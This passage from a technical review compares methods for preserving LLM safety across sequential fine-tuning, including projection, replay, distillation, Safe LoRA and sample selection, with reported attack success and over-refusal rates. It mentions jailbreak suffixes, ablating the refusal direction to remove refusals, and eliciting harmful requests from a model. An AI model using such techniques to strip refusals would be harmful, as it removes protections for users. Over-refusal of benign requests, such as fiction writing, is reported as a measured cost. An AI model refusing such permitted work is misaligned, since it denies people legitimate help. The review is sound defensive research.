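D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, p_t is the model being trained on task t, and p_{t−1} is the model after training on the previous task. The gradient of this loss bypasses the projection.

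After each task, a classifier judges the model's answers to 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench. If the refusal rate falls below 95% of its original value, the trainer runs 200 repair steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data. The trainer also projects the gradients in these steps, which is odd because projection removes the directions in which the safety examples have the most influence. Repair still raised the monitored score by 2.7 points on average. Either the relaxed projection kept enough of the safety gradient, or directions outside V also affect safety.

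Finally, the trainer recalculates F on the new model and merges the resulting directions with the old ones before the next task.

### Five tasks in a row

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, using 5,000 examples and three passes per task. An appendix adds finance and science. The safety score is the average of three percentages: the refusal rate on HarmBench, the score on TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions), and 100 minus a measure of social bias. The results are averages over five random seeds.

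| Method | Start | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data in every task | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad was the best of the other methods, but it still lost 37 points over the five tasks, compared with about 10 for SafeAnchor.

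SafeAnchor had little effect on task performance. After three tasks, its average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. After five, it was slightly ahead, at 58.9 compared with 57.8, perhaps because the constraint also reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks. Final safety scores ranged only from 83.9 to 85.2 across all six orders of the first three tasks. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety fell over three tasks from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor, to 63.8 with SafeGrad and to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA.

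SafeAnchor also preserved refusals better under attack. When harmful requests carried suffixes optimized to break refusals, Llama refused 78.4% of them after three fine-tuning tasks with SafeAnchor, 54.6% with SafeGrad and 31.2% with ordinary LoRA. The attack was weaker than usual, with 20 optimization steps instead of 500.

None of the eight benchmarks measures over-refusal. SafeAnchor scored slightly higher than ordinary LoRA on chat quality (6.21 versus 6.08), so the model was not refusing everything. But it could still be refusing many harmless requests that look suspicious.

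O-LoRA scored 48.7 after three tasks, only 5 points more than ordinary LoRA. Its design would suggest a small gain, because it keeps the tasks' adapters apart but does nothing specific for safety. Safe LoRA scored 61.3. However, when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it over three tasks of their own, it reduced harmful compliance on Llama but not on Mistral at the same setting.

However, O-LoRA did much better in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which trained three models on general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 10.0% with O-LoRA and 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. On another set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's average rate over the training stages was 16.5% with O-LoRA and 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Training was gentler than in the SafeAnchor experiments,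 with half the learning rate and one pass over each dataset instead of three.

Keeping the tasks apart does not seem to explain this benefit. On Qwen2.5-7B, O-LoRA lost more performance on earlier tasks than ordinary fine-tuning (backward transfer of −8.8 points versus −1.7), yet it preserved refusals better. The penalty may instead work by limiting how much each new adapter changes the model. However, O-LoRA's average task score on Llama-3.1-8B was slightly higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, which counts against this explanation.

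### How much of the effect was projection

The SafeAnchor ablation adds the components one at a time, again over three tasks on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Version | Safety | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and anchor loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full system, with monitoring and repair | 85.2 | 61.4 |
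| Full system without subspace updates | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Strict projection alone accounts for 36 of the 41.6 points that the full system gained over ordinary LoRA. This is the most direct evidence that projection can protect safety across several tasks. However, the experiment tested the anchor loss and the repairs only together with projection, so it does not show that projection was necessary. The anchor loss alone might have recovered many of the same points.

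Relaxing the projection improved both safety and task performance, even though it allowed more movement in the protected directions. Strict projection may have forced the model to learn the tasks through larger changes in other directions, which may have harmed safety more than a little movement in the protected directions would have.

The small size of the protected subspace is even more surprising. In the matrices the researchers analyzed, about 8 directions in a space of 131,072 adapter parameters covered 90% of the eigenvalue sum. Removing 8 random directions from a gradient would reduce its squared length by about 0.006%. Removing these 8 preserved 36 points of safety and lowered task performance by more than 4 points, so the task gradients must have had large components along them.

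That is possible, since the start of a response matters both for refusing and for answering in a new format. But the model still had 131,064 other directions in which to learn the same behavior, and if the redundancy argument is right, it would use them. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that removing directions from a finished update reduced harm and useful learning together, while SafeAnchor's projection preserved safety far more than it reduced task performance. The results may differ because SafeAnchor applies the constraint at every step. SafeAnchor's results do not seem to have been replicated independently, and this is the one that most needs replication.

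### What happened to the protected directions

The researchers also measured how far the subspace turned. The average cosine between the directions before and after a task was 0.91 for medicine, 0.89 for law and 0.87 for code. From the start of the first task to the end of the third, it was 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees. Two random subspaces of this size would have a cosine of 0.006. If the three turns had been unrelated, the overall cosine would have been about 0.91 × 0.89 × 0.87 = 0.70. So either the directions turned partly back toward where they started, or some of each measured turn was noise.

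When the original and current directions are 35 degrees apart, an update orthogonal to the original can still have up to 57% of its length along the current one (sin 35° ≈ 0.57). It makes sense, then, that safety was 5 points lower when the subspace was kept fixed. But the version with the fixed subspace still scored 80.1, so the directions measured before the first task were useful through all three tasks.

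The way SafeAnchor merges old and new directions weakens the protection. Suppose that the old subspace is a single direction v and the new one is a single direction v′, with a cosine of c between them. The trainer sets them side by side as columns and takes a singular value decomposition, which gives two directions with squared singular values of

$$1 + c \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - c$$

If c is 0.9, the first direction has 95% of the total, so the 90% rule keeps it and drops the second. The kept direction lies halfway between v and v′, about 13 degrees from each. An update orthogonal to it can still have up to 22% of its length along v′, the direction that matters for the current model. Gradient Projection Memory would fully protect both directions, but its subspace would grow.

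SafeAnchor's subspace stayed at about 8 directions through all three tasks, which the paper cites as a sign that the free space is not running out. But the merging rule guarantees this stability as long as the average cosine between old and new directions is at least 0.8, because merging then never requires more directions than either set had. With so few protected directions, lack of space is not the main worry anyway.

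More seriously, the stored directions may not correspond to the same weight changes in the next task. In the published algorithm, each task starts a new adapter, but V describes directions among the entries of the old one. Suppose a layer has two weights and the adapter changes them by b × (a₁, a₂). If the first adapter has a = (1, 0) and the next starts with a = (0, 1), changing b moves the first weight in the first task but the second weight in the next. A trainer who protects b because the first weight matters for refusals would then be protecting the second weight instead.

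The old coordinates would keep most of their meaning if the trainer continued the same adapter or started every adapter from the same random values. The trainer could also translate the protected directions into changes to the full weights. The paper doesn't describe any of these methods, but its measurements suggest that the experiments used one of them or something similar. The cosines across the second and third tasks were 0.89 and 0.87, whereas with fresh random values in a rank-16 adapter, even an unchanged safety gradient would typically have a cosine of only about 0.25 with its earlier value. Anyone who implements the algorithm exactly as written may get much weaker protection.

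### Why the loss is steady

SafeAnchor's safety score fell by 1.6, 2.7, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points over the five tasks, or about 2 points per task. The anchor loss could produce just such a pattern, because it compares each model with the previous one and not with the original. Suppose that every task pulls some safety-relevant output x away from its reference value with a constant force a, and that the penalty pulls it back with strength k. Training then settles at

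$$x = x_{\text{ref}} + \frac{a}{k}$$

If the reference is the original model, x ends every task a/k away from its original value, whereas if the reference is the previous model, each task adds another a/k, for a total of na/k after n tasks. A trainer could easily use the original model as the reference by storing its output probabilities on the safety prompts once. This might not help much, because the anchor loss contributed only 1.3 points over three tasks.

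In the full system, only the repair trigger uses the original model as a reference, and it is meant to measure only refusals. Everything else, including the new Fisher information, comes from a model that has already changed.

The pattern also suggests that different tasks push the model's outputs in similar directions. If the directions were unrelated, the damage would grow in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, and a total loss of 9.8 points after five tasks would imply a loss of 4.4 after the first. The actual first loss was 1.6. This is only a hint, because a safety score does not directly measure how far outputs have moved.

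The measurements stop at five tasks, so the figures that follow are extrapolations. If SafeAnchor kept losing 2 points per task, its score would be about 72 after ten tasks and 52 after twenty. If each task removed the same share of the remaining score (about 2.2%), the score would be 73 after ten tasks and 58 after twenty. Five tasks are too few to tell which pattern holds, and both extrapolations assume no sudden collapse like AlphaEdit's.

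Another reason to be cautious about the exact slope is that the paper uses 91.4 both as the composite safety score before fine-tuning and as the baseline refusal rate for the repair trigger, and neither meaning fits the other figures. A refusal rate on 200 prompts must be a multiple of 0.5%, but 91.4 is not, and neither are the 86.4 and 88.7 given for a single run before and after repair. If the trigger used the composite score instead, repair would have kept every run above 86.8 (95% of 91.4), and the average after three tasks could not have been 85.2.

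The composite is also suspiciously high. A model that refused every harmful request and showed no bias would still need a TruthfulQA score of 74.2 to reach a composite of 91.4. The three newer models in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* scored at most about 50% after fine-tuning, although researchers score TruthfulQA in several ways. These problems probably don't explain the gaps of 27 points or more between SafeAnchor and the other methods, but they leave it unclear whether the loss of 2 points per task comes from fewer refusals, less truthfulness or more bias.

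### Six tasks on a model that reads images

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, used one more task. They gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on driving scenes, image classification, captioning, finance, science questions and reading text in images. Their method, HPA, edits the weights after each task without changing the training itself.

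HPA begins by restoring some columns of each weight matrix to the values they had before the task. A column holds the weights that multiply one input of the layer. HPA estimates how much the change in each column matters for safety and for the new task, then restores a share of the columns that falls from 15% in the first layer to 5% in the last. The safety estimate needs eight harmful requests, with refusals that the safety-trained model wrote.

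For the other columns, HPA removes the part of the update ΔW that is parallel to the old weights W:

$$\Delta W \;\leftarrow\; \Delta W - \frac{\langle \Delta W, W\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}\,W$$

Orthogonal parameter adjustment removes only one direction out of millions from each update, the one that scales the whole weight matrix up or down. Despite its name, it does not protect old outputs the way Gradient Projection Memory does. For example, if the old weights are (1, 1), the method leaves the update (1, −1) unchanged because it is orthogonal to them, but this update changes the output on the old input (1, 0) by 1.

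The table shows the average attack success rate over three safety tests after all six tasks. Safe Delta is designed to preserve safety in a single fine-tuning run. In the last column, 0.1% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

| Method | Original data | 0.1% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6% | 58.2% |
| Safe Delta | 5.0% | 24.3% |
| HPA | 4.8% | 7.2% |

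In the ablation, which used the data with harmful examples, restoring old weights accounted for nearly all of the safety improvement. Restoring the columns most important for safety reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 6.0% without any orthogonal step. When Wang and colleagues also considered the new task in choosing columns, the rate rose to 9.7%, and adding the orthogonal step lowered it to 7.2%. The orthogonal step helped more with retaining the tasks, reducing average forgetting from 7.0 to 3.9 points.

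Fine-tuning on six successive tasks does not break safety if the trainer partly undoes each update, but this is little evidence about projection. HPA also restores columns only to their values from the previous task, so any damage it misses remains in the reference for the next task. The safety tests, like SafeAnchor's, did not measure over-refusal.

### Successive requests to forget

The original form of projection, which is based on layer inputs, has been tested on a sequence of unlearning requests. Unlearning trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. Each request creates a behavior that later requests should not disturb, much as safety training does. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) applies Gradient Projection Memory to the layer inputs that each forgotten text produces,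 in a method called COP.

The Adam-NSCL paper proves that protected outputs never change if the subspace spanned by the stored directions covers all the old layer inputs and the constraint applies to every trainable weight and to the optimizer's final step. Under those conditions, the trainer would not have to re-estimate the stored directions, which SafeAnchor requires, no matter how many fine-tuning requests followed.

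The experiments did not fully meet any of the conditions. COP kept at most 256 directions per layer for each request, the optimizer rescaled the gradients after projection, and the embeddings and normalization parameters could change freely. Belieni and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B five requests, each to forget two of the 200 fictitious authors it had learned about. The table gives the model's utility, a combined score for the knowledge it should keep. Utility was 0.599 at the start.

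| Unlearning method | After request 1 | After request 5 | After request 5, with COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (making the text less likely) | 0.524 | 0.159 | 0.461 |
| NPO (penalizing the text relative to the original model) | 0.584 | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| SimNPO (the same without the original model) | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| Training the model to decline to answer | 0.562 | 0.037 | 0.465 |

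The task in the last row is the closest to safety training. Without projection, teaching the model to decline questions about ten authors in five rounds destroyed nearly all of its useful knowledge, presumably because it began to decline everything. Projection preserved most of that knowledge. It did not always help, though. When Belieni and colleagues had a larger model forget real people, NPO ended with the same utility with and without COP.

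These results are weaker evidence that projection preserves old behavior, because all the requests trained the model to forget, so later ones tended to reinforce earlier ones. With plain gradient ascent, the share of the forgotten text that the model could still reproduce fell from 0.71 to 0.30 as requests accumulated. With COP it fell only to 0.63. Fine-tuning on a customer's dataset full of compliant answers would instead train the model against refusing.

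Five requests also brought the model fairly close to its capacity. At 256 directions per request, COP may have protected up to 1,280 directions after the fifth. Most layers of Llama-3.2-1B take 2,048 inputs, so they could have no unprotected directions left after eight requests. A lower limit on directions per request would leave more room for later requests but protect less of each earlier one.

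*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* (ICLR 2026) describes a method that stores a few gradient directions from earlier requests instead of layer inputs. The paper reports a better balance between forgetting and utility than gradient ascent or NPO alone. As with Orthogonal Gradient Descent, the protection is approximate even in theory, so a longer sequence of requests would be a harder test.

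## Projection compared with replay, distillation and data selection

A trainer with a few hundred safety examples can mix them into the data for each new task. This method, called replay, is simpler than turning the examples into protected directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay over several tasks and also measured over-refusal, which the SafeAnchor and HPA experiments did not.

### Two uses of the same 500 examples

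The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in a row: writing Python code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they trained on each set for three passes. They tried all six possible task orders.

To every task they added the same 500 safety examples. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. They chose only requests that the original model already handled correctly. The loss was

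$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,\lVert z_\theta - z_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$$

L_answers trains the model to produce the stored answers, which is supervised replay. The last term is distillation, which compares z_θ, the model's raw scores for every possible next token, with the original model's scores on the same texts. Switching α and β on or off gives four versions, with neither term, either one alone, or both.

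With neither term, harmful compliance rose in all six orders. On average, Mistral's attack success rate climbed 16.6 points to 68.7%, and Llama's climbed 27.7 points to 33.5%. The final rate depended heavily on the order, ranging from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama.

Both models ended worst when the science questions came last. Some of this could be the measurement error that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, where a judge marks single-letter answers as unsafe. But the answer format can't be the whole explanation, because the science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, compared with an average of 47.7% when they came last.

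Repeated training on one kind of task also made the models less safe. Three successive runs on code, with a third as much data in total, raised the attack success rate by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

The next table compares the four versions. It averages over three of the six orders, so the figures for ordinary fine-tuning differ slightly from those above. Over-refusal is the share of requests refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a list of harmless requests chosen to be difficult.

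| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation changed no figure by more than 6 points. The models learned the three tasks about equally well in all four versions, so a developer who checked only task scores would have missed the difference.

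Replay also adds training steps, which might have affected the comparison. To check, the researchers ran ordinary fine-tuning with the same batches and number of steps as replay, but without either safety term. Attack success rates were 71.2% on Mistral and 41.7% on Llama, so the extra steps don't explain the improvement. A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B showed the same contrast in one task order. Over-refusal rose from 79.0% to 91.6% with supervised replay and to 82.4% with distillation.

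### Why keeping old behavior differs from making a model safer

The two terms pull differently even on identical examples. Suppose the model refuses one of the stored harmful requests with probability 0.9, and let z be the score that produces this probability through the usual logistic curve. The gradients of the two losses with respect to z are then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{answers}}}{\partial z} = 0.9 - 1 = -0.1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}(z - z_0)^2 = 2(z - z_0) = 0$$

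Supervised replay raises z from the first step, even though the model already refuses. Distillation has no effect until fine-tuning moves z away from its original value z₀, and then it pulls z back toward z₀.

If supervised replay raises the score by 3 on every request that looks dangerous, the refusal rate could rise from 40% to 93% for a harmful request and from 10% to 69% for a harmless look-alike. These numbers are invented, but Mistral's results follow the same pattern.

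Distillation and exact projection can at best reproduce the original model, which for Mistral means an attack success rate of about 52%. That suits a developer who is satisfied with the original model and only wants to teach it something else, but one who considers 52% unacceptable needs more safety training.

How much over-refusal such training causes depends partly on the mixture of examples. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cut the share of harmful requests in the buffer from 70% to 50%, with both loss terms on, Mistral's over-refusal fell by 11 points in one task order and 15 in another. Its attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

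*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Adding an equal number of harmless requests worded like attacks cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on such requests from 74–84% to 30–51%, but attack success on one test rose by 3 to 5 points. Simply adding more safety data tends to have the opposite effect. In experiments on three models, *DataRx* (2026) found that larger shares of safety data generally led to fewer harmful answers but more over-refusal.

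Using both loss terms gave Llama a better result than supervised replay alone. Attack success was just as low, and over-refusal on the easier XSTest list fell from 24.9% to 10.5%. On Mistral, XSTest over-refusal fell from 28.0% to 17.3%, but attack success rose from 1.0% to 7.1%. Across all six orders, the combination kept both models below their original attack success rates.

The researchers also report that the two terms' effects on attack success are not additive, but this is weak evidence about how the terms interact, because on Llama adding the two separate reductions would predict an impossible attack success rate of −32%.

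### Safe LoRA on the same sequences

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA to the finished adapters from ordinary fine-tuning. Safe LoRA uses the difference between chat and base weights to project a matrix's update, but only when the cosine between the original and projected versions is at or below a threshold. They set this threshold to 0.5 for both models.

On Llama, projection lowered the average attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%, which is still below the 72.4% measured before any fine-tuning. Attack success moved 55% of the way back to its original value, and over-refusal moved 53%. We would expect this if Safe LoRA works largely by deleting part of the update, as its formula suggests.

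On Mistral, the same threshold didn't help. Attack success was 72.4%, compared with 69.6% without projection. In a separate test on one task order, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original 52.1%. No cosine exceeds 1, so at that setting Safe LoRA projects every matrix, which may have erased most of what the model had learned from the three tasks. The researchers didn't measure task performance after projection.

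The test also provides little evidence about projection during training. Each adapter was projected only after the whole sequence had finished, so the second and third adapters were trained on top of unprojected ones.

### Refusals without the refusal direction

Several protection methods assume that a model stays safe if its internal representation of refusal stays the same. To test this, the researchers computed a refusal direction for each model before and after fine-tuning. At one middle layer, they took the average hidden state on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and new directions, where 1 means no rotation.

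| Training | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, attack success | Llama, cosine | Llama, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.74 | 69.6% | 0.89 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.72 | 1.0% | 0.83 | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.98 | 46.7% | 0.99 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.96 | 7.1% | 0.99 | 1.4% |

Supervised replay rotated Mistral's direction as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, but the model trained with replay refused almost every harmful request, while the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning complied with most of them. Rotation is therefore not a reliable sign of lost safety.

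Behavior can also change while the direction stays stable. With both loss terms, the direction in Mistral kept a cosine of 0.96, but the model's attack success rate fell by 45 points and its over-refusal rose by 47.

They then removed each model's own current refusal direction from its hidden states and counted how many refusals disappeared:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h$$

On Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. On Mistral the gap was narrower, with 32% eliminated after distillation and 19% after replay. Something else must have produced the remaining refusals in the Llama replay model, perhaps another direction, or the same kind of direction at a different layer. The test used one layer per model and 60 harmful requests, so it can't show where the new refusals came from.

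Penalizing movement along the original direction, as ProCon does, may still help keep a model close to its starting behavior, but a trainer cannot infer the attack success rate from that direction.

### Six methods after one fine-tuning run

Alssum and colleagues compared more methods than anyone else discussed here, but tested them after only one fine-tuning run. They first safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on math, movie-review sentiment or Python code. Methods that needed stored safety examples used 250 for math and sentiment and 500 for code.

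The table covers the main methods on math and code. In the last two columns, 10% of the customer's data was harmful.

| Method | Math | Code | Math, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| A-GEM (projection) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 6.8% |
| Distillation on safety examples | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Matching hidden states on the customer's data | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
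| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 8.7% | – | – |
| Supervised replay | – | – | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Safe LoRA | – | – | 24.4% | 35.5% |

With distillation, the attack success rate was below 1% in this study, compared with 46.7% on Mistral in the sequential study. The most obvious explanation is that distillation in this study preserved a model that had just been through safety training.

With harmless data, projection did as well as distillation and reduced task performance slightly less. This is surprising because A-GEM removes only the part of each update that directly opposes refusals, and Guo and colleagues' results suggested that this would miss most of the harm. One possible explanation is that A-GEM checks for conflict again at every step, so it can catch an example that is neutral at the start but opposes refusals after the weights have changed.

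With harmful data, safety degraded much more under projection. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the two objectives. It probably also matters that A-GEM can only prevent first-order increases in the safety loss at each step, whereas distillation pushes the model back after safety has degraded.

Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, failed on math. On code, it blocked so much learning that the model solved 8.5% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

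Matching hidden states needs no stored safety data, because it uses the customer's own examples to keep the model's last hidden states close to the original ones. Its results need checking, since the attack success rates with and without harmful data are identical to one decimal place on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error. When the harmful share rose from 10% to 20%, the method's attack success rate on math jumped to 55.6%, while the rate for distillation on safety examples stayed at 3.5%.

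In the runs with 10% harmful data, distillation gave over-refusal rates between 8.9% and 16.1%, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives no rate for the model before fine-tuning, so distillation may have raised over-refusal or only preserved it, though the sequential study makes preservation more likely. Over-refusal was not reported for A-GEM, so this comparison doesn't show whether projection achieves the same safety with fewer false refusals.

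### Safety data that the model writes itself

Both studies relied on existing safety data, which someone who downloads an open model often lacks. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model generate a substitute. They tell the model that it has refused a request on some topic, such as weapons or privacy, and ask it to repeat the request. They also supply the opening words of the reply, so the model continues with a plausible harmful request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics and filter out duplicates, nonsense and off-topic requests.

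The model then answers its own requests, and a second model flags unsafe answers. For each flagged answer, the trainer tells the model that the request is harmful, asks it to refuse, and stores the refusal. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, split as evenly as possible between requests the model first answered safely and those it answered unsafely.

The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over four safety tests. The last two columns also average over five fine-tuning tasks, each starting from the original model.

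| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Generated replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 13.68% |

All four models ended safer than they began, so the method did more than preserve old behavior. On Llama, most of the improvement came from replacing unsafe answers with refusals. Replaying the model's answers uncorrected gave a rate of 5.91%, hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58%.

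Generated data works as a substitute for the original under two conditions. If D_s and μ_s are the original distributions of requests and answers, D̂ is the distribution of generated requests and P_θ is the model's own distribution of answers, the mismatch between the two datasets is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

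The first term is small if the generated requests resemble the original ones, and the second is small if the model learned its safety training well. OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models with published training data, so the researchers could compare generated data with the original only for that model. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated requests scored 0.455 and the answers 0.646, compared with averages of 0.293 and 0.244 for three public safety datasets. Fang and colleagues call the mismatch in requests minimal, but 0.455 seems too low to justify that description. Still, replaying the generated data protected OLMo-2 slightly better than replaying the original.

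Public data can be a poor replacement. Mixing in only the BeaverTails answers labeled safe still raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 31.6%, five times the rate after ordinary fine-tuning.

More generated data didn't always help either. Raising its share from 10% to 30% increased Llama's rate of harmful answers on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%. The paper attributes this to noise in the additional data. Another possibility is that the corrected refusals ran out, since fewer than 10% of the generated answers were unsafe to begin with. The larger mixture would then contain a smaller share of the examples that helped most.

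The experiments did not measure over-refusal, but there is some reason to expect it. The paper's example of an unsafe answer is Llama agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, a request that many people would consider legitimate. A model trained to refuse such requests will score well on harmfulness tests but be less useful for writing fiction.

### Leaving out risky training examples

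A trainer can also protect safety by choosing which of the customer's examples the model trains on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* discards the examples in each batch with unusually high or low loss, computes a separate gradient for each remaining example, and trains only on the 20% whose gradient lengths are closest to the median.

The largest gradients came mainly from examples with very short answers, which averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with gradients near the median size. A chat model tends to answer at length, so training it to give a one-word answer requires a large correction. This fits the finding that science questions did the most damage at the end of a sequence, though the sequential study didn't measure gradients.

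The researchers tested this on the same four-task sequence on which O-LoRA had preserved refusals well. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Matching the original model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
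| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Moderate gradients only | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection helped a little, probably because less training does less damage. Choosing moderate gradients helped much more, and average task scores were about as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Choosing the shortest gradients was safer still, with rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but task scores were 1 to 2 points lower than with moderate gradients.

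Gradient clipping, a common precaution that limits the length of every gradient, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate only to 31.2%. Clipping shortens the steps from risky examples but doesn't change their direction.

Distillation, which trains the model to match the original model's outputs, barely helped here, although it had worked well in the other two studies. This is probably because this version used no safety examples, so it constrained the model's outputs on customer tasks but not its answers to harmful requests.

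The averages don't show how widely the rate varied between stages, and task order mattered again. In two other orders on Llama, sample selection reduced the rate to about 1%, while random selection gave 7.8% and 15.5%. The selection rule is also relative. It always keeps the middle of the batch, so if a customer's dataset consists entirely of one-word answers, the median example may be as risky as the rest.

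### Data, cost and combinations

The table sets these methods beside the two projection methods that researchers have tested over several tasks.

| Method | Safety data | Extra work | Over-refusal | Tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay | 500 examples with answers | About 10% more training steps | Rose sharply on Mistral | 3 |
| Distillation | The same, plus the original model's scores | About 10% more steps, plus storage | Stayed close to the original | 3 |
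| Generated replay | None | About 13 minutes on one GPU, once per model | Not measured | 1 |
| Sample selection | None | 50% more training time | Not measured | 4 |
| Safe LoRA | None, but needs the base model | No further training | Moved back toward the original | 3 |
| SafeAnchor | 500 examples with answers | New Fisher matrices and safety tests after each task | Not measured | 5 |

Distillation can require a lot of storage. Llama-3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, and each position in an answer needs a score for every one of them. If the 500 stored answers average 200 tokens, the scores take about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. A trainer can avoid storing the scores by keeping the original model loaded and recomputing them. Either way, the reference is the original model, unlike in SafeAnchor's anchor loss.

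The studies in the table do not establish whether projection or replay protects safety better, because their results for replay conflict. In the *SafeAnchor* experiments, a model with 10% safety data in every task lost 27 points of safety over three tasks, while SafeAnchor lost 6. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used almost the same share and nearly eliminated harmful compliance. The difference may be partly because SafeAnchor's safety score also counts truthfulness and social bias, which replaying refusals would not necessarily protect. The sequential study did not test projection during training, so the fairest comparison, on the same tasks with both safety measures, is missing.

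Combining methods is most useful when they do different jobs. Projection slows drift but cannot reverse drift that has already happened, so SafeAnchor adds corrective replay when refusals fall too far. If a model's safety behavior is poor to begin with, a trainer could first run safety training on a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless requests, then use distillation or projection to preserve the result. Alssum and colleagues in effect did this with Llama-2, and it worked well for one run.

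Some evidence from outside safety research suggests that replay and gradient control complement each other. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that combining replay with an update rule that promotes agreement between gradients from different batches helped models retain old knowledge and learn new tasks better than replay alone. For safety, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* suggests pairing its selection rule with O-LoRA. Trying this would require few extra resources, since O-LoRA added only 3% to training time and neither method needs safety data.
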